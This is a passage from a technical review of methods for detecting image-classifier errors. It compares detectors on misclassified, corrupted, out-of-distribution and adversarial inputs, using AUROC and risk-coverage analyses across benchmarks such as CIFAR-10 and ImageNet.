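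Both house numbers and FGSM examples vary more than ordinary pictures along the weak directions, which the Mahalanobis distance magnifies. So the detector mostly relies on activity that hardly affects the label. An unusual input may disturb those directions as a side effect and get the wrong label for some other reason.

### Training the joint detector

Gorbett and Blanchard extended detection to all four kinds of error. They used three already trained networks, one each for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. For each picture, they recorded the penultimate activations $h(x)$ and the softmax probabilities $p(x)$, with the probabilities sorted from largest to smallest. Sorting puts the maximum softmax probability first and removes which class received which probability. For CIFAR-10, this gives 2,048 activations and ten probabilities, or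 2,058 features.

They then trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. Its score is

$$s(x)=w\cdot\big[h(x),\,\mathrm{sort}\,p(x)\big]+b,$$

with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and a positive score means "erroneous".

The correct group consisted of unaltered test pictures that the network classified correctly. The erroneous group contained misclassified test pictures, corrupted pictures that the network got wrong, successful attacks on pictures it had got right, and pictures from other datasets. Gorbett and Blanchard removed the CIFAR-100 classes that resemble those of CIFAR-10, leaving 74 classes. They used equal numbers of correct and erroneous pictures. They also used five-fold cross-validation, which trains a detector on four fifths of the data and scores it on the remaining fifth, five times, with a different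 fifth held out each time.

For all the errors combined, their abstract gives an AUROC of 0.973 for CIFAR-10, 0.957 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.941 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet networks, but not the ImageNet one, had outlier exposure, which means they were trained to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar pictures, here taken from a set of 80 million small web images and a larger version of ImageNet. Without this training, the linear detector scored 0.969 on CIFAR-10 and 0.931 on Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet, the results table lists 0.941 as the area under the precision-recall curve, a different measure, and 0.947 as the AUROC. The two column labels are probably swapped, because the other results tables put the AUROC first. The ImageNet figures below assume that they are.

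The table gives each detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10. In every row but the last, the linear detector was trained for that row's kind of error.

| Errors on CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax probability | Linear detector | Outlier exposure alone | Outlier exposure and linear detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.927 | 0.935 |
| New classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.925 | 0.970 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
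| Corrupted | 0.945 | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.975 |
| FGSM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| PGD | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| All kinds together | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.871 | 0.973 |

The linear detector outperformed confidence on every kind of error, though only slightly on ordinary misclassifications. There were only 475 misclassified pictures, while nearly every other set had thousands. The combined score therefore depends very little on them, unless Gorbett and Blanchard also balanced the kinds against each other.

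A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. On ImageNet, a threshold that caught 95% of the errors also flagged 27.7% of the correctly classified pictures. If one picture in 20 were an error, about 85% of the alarms would be false.

### Why PGD examples need their own detector

The joint detector missed PGD examples. The networks gave them a top probability of nearly 100% on average, compared with 80% for correctly classified ImageNet pictures and 86% for correctly classified Tiny ImageNet pictures. On every other kind of error, the networks were less confident than on correctly classified pictures. The score of 0.999 for PGD in the first column therefore requires treating high confidence as the sign of an error, the opposite of the rule for the other rows.

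A linear detector gives the top probability a single weight, so it can treat either low or high values as suspicious, but not both. The other features could in principle make up for this, but Gorbett and Blanchard conclude that PGD examples need their own detector. A detector trained only on PGD examples was nearly perfect.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, by contrast, produces examples that the network classifies with low confidence. It searches for the smallest change that causes a wrong label, and the version used here did not also optimize for high confidence in that label, so its examples lie just across the decision boundary. Confidence therefore varies even among adversarial examples for the same network, depending on how far past the boundary the attack moves the input.

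Networks trained with outlier exposure did better on new classes and FGSM but much worse on the Carlini-Wagner attack, where the AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.752. The networks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### One direction from four separate signatures

A single linear detector can work for all four kinds of error even when they have nothing in common. Suppose the features of correctly classified pictures form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1, and each kind of error forms a similar cloud centered 4 units away. Suppose also that the four shifts are at right angles to each other, so that no kind resembles another. A detector for one kind measures features along that kind's own shift and has an AUROC of 0.998. A joint detector can measure them along the sum of the four shifts. Each kind is 2 units from the correct cases in that direction, which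 gives an AUROC of 0.92.

Detectors in this example can also tell any two kinds of error apart almost perfectly. Gorbett and Blanchard found the same for real errors when they trained linear detectors on pairs of kinds from CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.935 for corrupted pictures against CIFAR-100 pictures and at least 0.98 for the other five pairs. The maximum softmax probability alone gave AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.68 on the same pairs. The kinds of error therefore have similar confidence but different hidden activations.

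Easy separation does not rule out a shared signature, so leaving one kind out of the training data is a better test. In the example with four unrelated shifts, a detector trained on three kinds would score 0.5 on the fourth, no better than guessing. Gorbett and Blanchard ran this test on CIFAR-10 with one dataset for each kind:

| Kind left out of training | AUROC on that kind | Maximum softmax probability on the same kind |
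|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 0.863 | 0.930 |
| House numbers | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| Corrupted | 0.952 | 0.945 |
| FGSM | 0.822 | 0.830 |

All four results are far above 0.5, so the kinds share something. This is the study's best evidence for a common signature. But detection of FGSM fell from 0.999 when the training data included it to 0.822 when it didn't, so most of what made it easy to detect was specific to FGSM.

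The last column shows that on an unfamiliar kind of error, the joint detector did slightly better than confidence alone in two cases and worse in the other two. Confidence is one of the detector's features, so the kinds may share little more than a tendency to lower it, with the exception of PGD examples, which don't have that tendency.

The hidden activations contain some information that confidence does not. Gorbett and Blanchard selected erroneous CIFAR-10 inputs, excluding PGD examples, that the network classified with a top probability above 0.99999. On these inputs, confidence was barely better than chance at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.513, while the linear detector still reached 0.922. However, they had trained the detector on the same kinds of error, so it could have relied on a separate signal for each kind.

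### Separation in 2,058 dimensions

The 475 misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures and an equal number of correctly classified ones make 950 points with 2,058 coordinates each. If no point is an exact linear combination of the others, a flat boundary can perfectly separate any two groups they are split into, even if the split is random. It is enough to find weights that give every point in one group a score of +1 and every point in the other a score of −1. This means solving 950 linear equations with 2,058 unknowns, which is always possible under that condition.

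Perfect separation of the training pictures is therefore no evidence of a signature. Only the scores on held-out pictures count, and they would be about 0.5 if the groups were assigned by coin toss. This objection applies mainly to the small tests. On Tiny ImageNet there were only 328 features and usually thousands of pictures, and the joint detector still scored 0.931.

Gorbett and Blanchard attribute their detector's success to high dimensionality. They cite stochastic separation theorems, which show that in enough dimensions a flat boundary can separate sets of points with probability close to one. If this explanation is right, it weakens the case for a common cause, because the detector could work even if the errors were unrelated.

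Held-out scores have a different weakness, because cross-validation takes the held-out pictures from the same datasets as the training pictures, and a detector can do well by recognising the dataset. On ImageNet, the linear detector scored 1.000 on corrupted pictures and 0.983 on photographs of scenes, but 0.898 on ordinary misclassifications, which come from the same collection as the correctly classified pictures. Ford and colleagues saw with JPEG compression that a change in file processing can affect a network strongly, and a detector could respond to such differences without learning anything about errors.

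One follow-up test partly addresses this concern. Gorbett and Blanchard took corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures that the network classified correctly and trained detectors to separate them from each kind of error. The hardest comparison was with corrupted pictures that the network misclassified, where the AUROC was still 0.956. Both groups had the same source and the same types of damage, so the features must carry information beyond which dataset a picture came from. They may still reflect how badly a picture is damaged, because the network is more likely to fail on heavily damaged pictures. A more direct test would be to run the joint detector on foggy pictures that the network classifies correctly and count the false alarms.

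### Separate scores for separate errors

In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) also used one procedure for more than one kind of input, but they expected each kind to leave a different pattern. Their method needs no examples of errors. At each layer, it finds the ordinary pictures whose activations are closest to those of the new input and counts their classes. It then calculates how unusual these counts are for a given class and combines the results from all layers into a number $q$, which is low when the input is atypical of that class.

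An attacked picture of a dog that the network labels "horse" should be atypical of horses but still look like a typical dog in some layers. If $\hat c$ is the predicted class, the score for adversarial examples is therefore

$$\log\frac{\max_{c\neq\hat c}\,q_c}{q_{\hat c}},$$

which is high when the input fits another class better than the predicted one. An otter has no true class on the list, so for out-of-distribution inputs Raghuram and colleagues use only $-\log q_{\hat c}$. They expect ordinary mistakes to follow a third pattern:

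| Input | Typical of the predicted class? | Typical of another class? | Adversarial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | Yes | No | Low |
| Ordinary misclassification | Yes | Yes | Medium |
| Adversarial example | No | Yes | High |
| New-class input | No | Not considered | Not used |

These are assumptions behind the design, not measurements. They fit the Squiggles experiments, in which ordinary mistakes clustered near the true boundary between the classes, where an input can be typical of both. If the assumptions are right, the score for out-of-distribution inputs would miss ordinary mistakes, because those mistakes look typical of the predicted class.

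This method beat five others in almost all tests on attacked pictures from CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset. On unfamiliar pictures, it beat the two other methods that need no examples of errors, but did worse than the Mahalanobis detector, which had trained on some unfamiliar pictures. *HALO* (2025) and Raghuram and colleagues both point out that attackers who know how a detector works can often design inputs it misses. Good results against standard attacks are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

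Researchers are still proposing joint detectors, such as the 2025 method of Capelli and colleagues, which combines confidence from several layers to detect three of the kinds: out-of-distribution, adversarial and misclassified inputs. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) suggest that scoring a finished network may not be enough, and that reliable detection may require a different training objective. They recorded which connections in a network's fully connected layers contribute most for each class. In a ResNet-50, the average difference between the classes' patterns was 0.227 on ImageNet pictures but 0.078 on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and other renditions. The ImageNet-R patterns were also close to those of the training classes. However, Khaitan and Banerjee compared whole classes and did not test a detector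 on single pictures.

*RAT* (2025) detects misclassified pictures with a measurement from research on adversarial attacks. Its confidence score is the robust radius, the distance a picture can move in input space before its label changes. A small radius suggests that the label is wrong. The score detected misclassified pictures better than the methods compared with it, both on clean pictures and on all 15 types of corruption in CIFAR-10-C. Misclassified pictures, whether clean or corrupted, therefore tend to be closer to a change of label than correctly classified ones.

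This connects ordinary and corrupted errors to the distance an attacker has to cover, but confidence may already reveal the same connection. In a two-class linear classifier, the gap between the logits is proportional to the distance from the boundary, so the robust radius and the maximum softmax probability rank all inputs identically. The two rankings can differ in a neural network, and the radius's better results suggest that they do. The radius may be less useful for inputs from new classes, because an image of an otter can be far from any boundary between cats, dogs and horses.

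## Detection scores compared across kinds of failure

A detector that recognises unfamiliar pictures well may be poor at recognising ordinary mistakes. Researchers can easily miss this because they usually test for only one or the other. Jaeger and colleagues tested the same scores on ordinary mistakes, corrupted pictures, other shifted inputs and inputs from new classes. If these errors share a strong signature, a score that detects one kind unusually well should also detect the others well.

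### Four fields with one task

Jaeger and colleagues found four research fields that aim to catch a classifier's errors but measure success differently. Misclassification detection measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. Out-of-distribution detection measures how well it separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, whether or not the answers are right. Selective classification lets the classifier abstain and measures the error rate on the inputs it still answers. Uncertainty quantification evaluates the predicted probabilities, which excludes any score that isn't a probability.

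The fields also use different baselines. ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor all train a network to estimate its own reliability, yet Jaeger and colleagues knew of no earlier comparison of the three.

All four fields can be described as the same task. A score $g(x)$ ranks the inputs, and the system accepts the classifier's answer if $g(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$ and rejects it otherwise. A good score ranks errors below correct answers.

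AUROC measures this ranking, but it can be misleading when a method also changes the network, because that changes which inputs are errors. A network with many easily detected errors can get a high AUROC. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had an AUROC of 0.889. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times with different neurons switched off at random and averages the probabilities, had 0.875. But the dropout network was more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.3%, so it had fewer errors to detect.

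Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures and gets two wrong. If it accepts all ten, the risk is 20%. If the two errors have the lowest scores, rejecting one picture lowers the risk to 11% and rejecting two lowers it to zero. Averaging the risk over every number of accepted pictures, from one to ten, gives 3.1%. If one of the errors instead has the fifth-highest score, the average is 9.5%. A classifier that makes three errors and gives them the lowest scores has a perfect AUROC of 1.0, but its average risk is 6.5%.

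By this measure, dropout did better than ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, with an average risk of 6.7% against 7.3%. Rejection can be very effective on familiar pictures. With Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10, rejecting the 10% of pictures with the lowest confidence cut the error rate from 4.94% to 1.37%.

### How the ranking changes with the kind of error

The benchmark covers six datasets, including wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and tissue slides from several hospitals. It includes ordinary test pictures, the 15 standard corruptions, shifted inputs such as images of unseen breeds or from unseen hospitals, and inputs from new classes, but no adversarial examples. Jaeger and colleagues compared 12 scores on small convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer.

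The new-class part of the test counts every picture from an unfamiliar class as an error and leaves out the familiar pictures that the network got wrong. It therefore measures how well a score separates new-class pictures from familiar ones that the network classified correctly.

The table compares the maximum softmax probability with the Mahalanobis distance on transformers trained on CIFAR-100. The two scores are comparable only within a row, because average risk also depends on how many of the inputs are errors.

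| Source of errors | Inputs that are errors (%) | Average risk, softmax (%) | Average risk, Mahalanobis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 8.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Corrupted pictures | 23.0 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Unseen sub-classes of known classes | 20.1 | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 54.8 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 54.8 | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 75.9 | 45.6 | 47.0 |

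The Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. Across all the datasets, it ranked first of the nine transformer scores on new classes in seven of eleven tests, but last on ordinary mistakes in five of six. It also came last on unseen animals in the wildlife photographs, so it isn't reliable even for new classes. The transformers were pretrained on ImageNet, so they had already been trained on the Tiny ImageNet classes that were missing from their labels.

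The reversal fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that this distance relies heavily on activity that hardly affects the label.

The largest raw logit showed a similar reversal. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.958 for the softmax score, but it was slightly worse at detecting the network's ordinary mistakes, at 0.926 against 0.937. The softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards, may still indicate whether an input resembles the training data.

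Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of errors. Their baseline has two versions, the plain softmax score and one averaged over dropout, and the better one depended on the network. On the transformer, the plain score ranked first or second of nine in every test with corrupted or otherwise shifted inputs. On the convolutional networks it was often in the middle, and it came tenth of 12 on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, with an average risk of 9.3% against 8.1% for the best score. Averaging over dropout did better on those networks, but with the transformer it failed badly on tissue slides from a new hospital. The conclusion holds for the two versions taken together, but neither was always close to the best.

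Rounding can also make the softmax score perform worse. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds values very close to 1 to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For the CIFAR-10 transformer, this affected about 82% of pictures and lowered the AUROC for ordinary mistakes from 0.949 to 0.859. Earlier comparisons that used such networks may therefore have made other methods look better than they were.

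### Ordinary mistakes on medical images

A separate benchmark of medical images, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022), gave a similar result for ordinary mistakes. It compared nine confidence scores, including the softmax baseline, on six datasets ranging from colon tissue to chest X-rays and retinal photographs. None of the others consistently beat the baseline. Repeating the comparison for most of the scores on two other network designs gave the same result.

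Unlike Jaeger and colleagues, they argue against comparing scores by risk-coverage curves. An ensemble, which averages several networks, is usually more accurate than a single network, so its curve can be lower even if it is no better at detecting its own mistakes. They used AUROC instead and kept the network and its training the same wherever possible. Risk-coverage curves show which complete system makes fewer undetected errors, while AUROC measures how well a score separates a network's errors from its correct predictions. Softmax did well on both, which makes the finding more convincing.

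Several of the methods had improved out-of-distribution detection in earlier work, but they did not improve detection of ordinary mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues did not test unfamiliar inputs, so this contrast is between their results and earlier ones on other data. Their medical test also included some shift, since the colon images used for training and testing came from different clinical centres. Jaeger and colleagues' results are better evidence for the contrast because they tested both kinds of input with the same scores.

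TrustScore compares an input's distance from the nearest training picture of another class with its distance from the nearest training picture of the predicted class. It did well on some datasets but much worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays. The network's features separated the classes less cleanly on those two datasets, which makes distances between features less informative.

Making a network's confidence better match how often it is right, known as improving its calibration, does not necessarily improve detection either. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated a calibrated model and an overconfident one that replaces every confidence $p$ with $0.9+0.1p$. The second model is badly calibrated, but it ranks the inputs in the same order, so both models' confidences detect mistakes with an AUROC of 0.82.

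### Rejecting the unfamiliar and rejecting errors

The fields also disagree about which inputs a detector should reject. The otter and the foggy dog show how three possible aims differ:

| Input | Detect any shift | Detect new classes | Detect errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog, labelled "dog" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Clear dog, labelled "cat" | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Foggy dog, labelled "dog" | Reject | Accept | Accept |
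| Foggy dog, labelled "cat" | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Otter, labelled "dog" | Reject | Reject | Reject |

If the classifier labels the foggy dog correctly, an error detector must accept the picture, but a detector of any shift must still reject it. Jaeger and colleagues' transformer classified 93.2% of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so a perfect detector of corruption would reject almost 14 correct answers for every error.

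Detectors meant only for new classes often reject shifted pictures of known classes too. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors and found that none could reject a large share of new-class pictures without also rejecting many shifted ones that the network had classified correctly. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* attributes much of the apparent success at detecting new classes to changes of source or style in the test pictures. It found that a simple model of low-level image statistics recognised those changes nearly perfectly. A high AUROC on a new dataset may therefore be weak evidence that a detector recognises new classes.

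*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes avoiding the conflict by having the detector flag inputs that the deployed model predicts incorrectly. The detector might then accept an image of a dog in fog for one network and reject it for another.

### New classes mistaken for familiar errors

Detectors also confuse new-class inputs with familiar pictures that the network gets wrong. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024) tested four detectors on a CIFAR-10 network, using textures, house numbers and scenes as the unfamiliar pictures. They set the threshold so that 95% of one group fell on the correct side, then measured the false positive rate, which is the share of the other group that fell on the wrong side. Depending on the detector, this rate was between 11% and 37% when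 the familiar pictures were correctly classified, and between 39% and 85% when they were misclassified.

The scores of new-class inputs were much closer to those of ordinary mistakes than to those of correct answers, which is evidence that the two groups partly share a signature. This similarity is a problem for a detector of new classes but an advantage for an error detector, which should reject both groups.

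LeVine and colleagues' own detector, AbeT, suggests a closer connection. The network computes a "temperature" $T(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each picture and divides its logits $g_c(x)$ by it. A higher temperature lowers the network's confidence, so training favours high temperatures for pictures that the network gets wrong. The detection score is

$$-\log\sum_c e^{g_c(x)/T(x)},$$

which is strongly negative for familiar inputs and closer to zero for unfamiliar ones. AbeT never sees unfamiliar pictures in training, yet it detected them with an average AUROC of 0.978 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.895 for the maximum softmax probability. LeVine and colleagues think it learns from the network's mistakes on training pictures and treats new classes like mistakes in sparsely populated regions of the data.

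If so, the detector should fail when the network makes too few mistakes to learn from. The test used MNIST digits as the familiar pictures and textures as the unfamiliar ones. After three passes through the training data, the network classified 88.3% of training digits correctly and the detector's AUROC was 0.955. After eight passes, the network classified 98.2% correctly and the AUROC fell to 0.079, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

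The collapse fits their explanation but does not establish it. After one pass, the network still got more than half of the digits wrong, yet the AUROC was only 0.373, so having many mistakes to learn from is not enough for good detection. Further training also changes much else about the network, so a cleaner experiment would keep the length of training fixed and vary only whether the temperature can learn from misclassified pictures.

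### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

Ordinary mistakes and errors on new classes might come from different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, as with the dim photograph of a dog or a cat. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, as with the otter. More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. If the two are separate causes of error, measures of them should respond differently to different errors.

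Researchers often estimate both by running a network many times with dropout. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's parameters in one run, and let $H$ be the entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the labels. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

$$H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\theta\,H\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]+I(y;\theta).$$

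The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty within a run. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the runs' predictions differ. Suppose every run gives "dog" and "cat" 50% each. The total is 0.69, all of it expected entropy. If half of the runs instead give "dog" 100% and the other half give "cat" 100%, the average probabilities and the total stay the same, but the total is now all mutual information. The average softmax probability therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

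Jaeger and colleagues tested whether the two terms behave as their names suggest, with expected entropy better at detecting ordinary mistakes and mutual information better at detecting new classes. Expected entropy was generally slightly better on ordinary mistakes, but mutual information had no consistent advantage on new classes. For a convolutional CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers, expected entropy had an AUROC of 0.962 and mutual information 0.904. With a CIFAR-100 network, mutual information was slightly better, at 0.886 against 0.865. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that these measurements do not clearly separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

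This result applies to particular measurements and doesn't refute the distinction. Runs with dropout differ only in which neurons are off, and they may all label an otter "dog" because they share their training. The amount of disagreement between them is then a poor measure of gaps in what the network has learned.

The distinction also depends on what counts as the data. No curve in the Squiggles dataset had an ambiguous label, but some loops were probably too small to show at the lower resolution. The resulting uncertainty is aleatoric if only the low-resolution picture is available, but avoidable if a sharper one can be taken. When a photograph has several valid labels, the uncertainty comes from the labelling rule rather than the picture.

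Even perfect measurements of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty would not identify the cause of each error. Epistemic uncertainty could be high for an otter, a cow on a beach and an adversarial example, although these errors call for different changes to training.

### From scores to causes

The reversals between softmax and the Mahalanobis distance are good evidence that errors on new classes and ordinary mistakes do not produce exactly the same signals in a network. They are weaker evidence of different causes, because one mechanism could produce different signals in different kinds of picture. The errors do tend to come with low confidence. On the CIFAR-100 transformers in the first table, the softmax score had an AUROC of at least 0.81 for every source of error. But confidence can be low for many reasons, and PGD examples, which Gorbett and Blanchard's joint detector missed, do not show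 this tendency.

A given score also doesn't imply the same risk of error for every kind of input. Jaeger and colleagues chose thresholds for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 to keep the error rate among accepted pictures at or below 15%. The thresholds worked on new ordinary pictures but began to fail as the pictures became more heavily corrupted. A score can therefore rank the errors within each group fairly well and still understate how common they are in one of the groups.

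*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for distinguishing shifts more finely, because the risks and suitable responses differ even within one type. For instance, denoising may suit some corrupted images but not others, and a single score used only to reject inputs can't guide that choice.

Some newer detectors look for a particular weakness. *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) targets a classifier's reliance on irrelevant attributes, such as the background behind a bird. A language model lists visible attributes of each class, such as a dog's snout or a cat's whiskers, and CLIP helps train a second classifier that matches pictures to those descriptions. Disagreement between the two classifiers signals a likely error. Subramanyam and colleagues report better results than several baselines, including softmax, on corruptions, changes of style, spurious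 correlations and unbalanced classes. They did not consider inputs from new classes.

The method's success doesn't show that irrelevant attributes caused the errors it catches. The second classifier also draws on CLIP's much broader training, so its predictions could differ from the first classifier's simply because they are more accurate. To test whether the background caused one bird to be misclassified, an experimenter would have to change only the background and check whether the original classifier then labeled the bird correctly.
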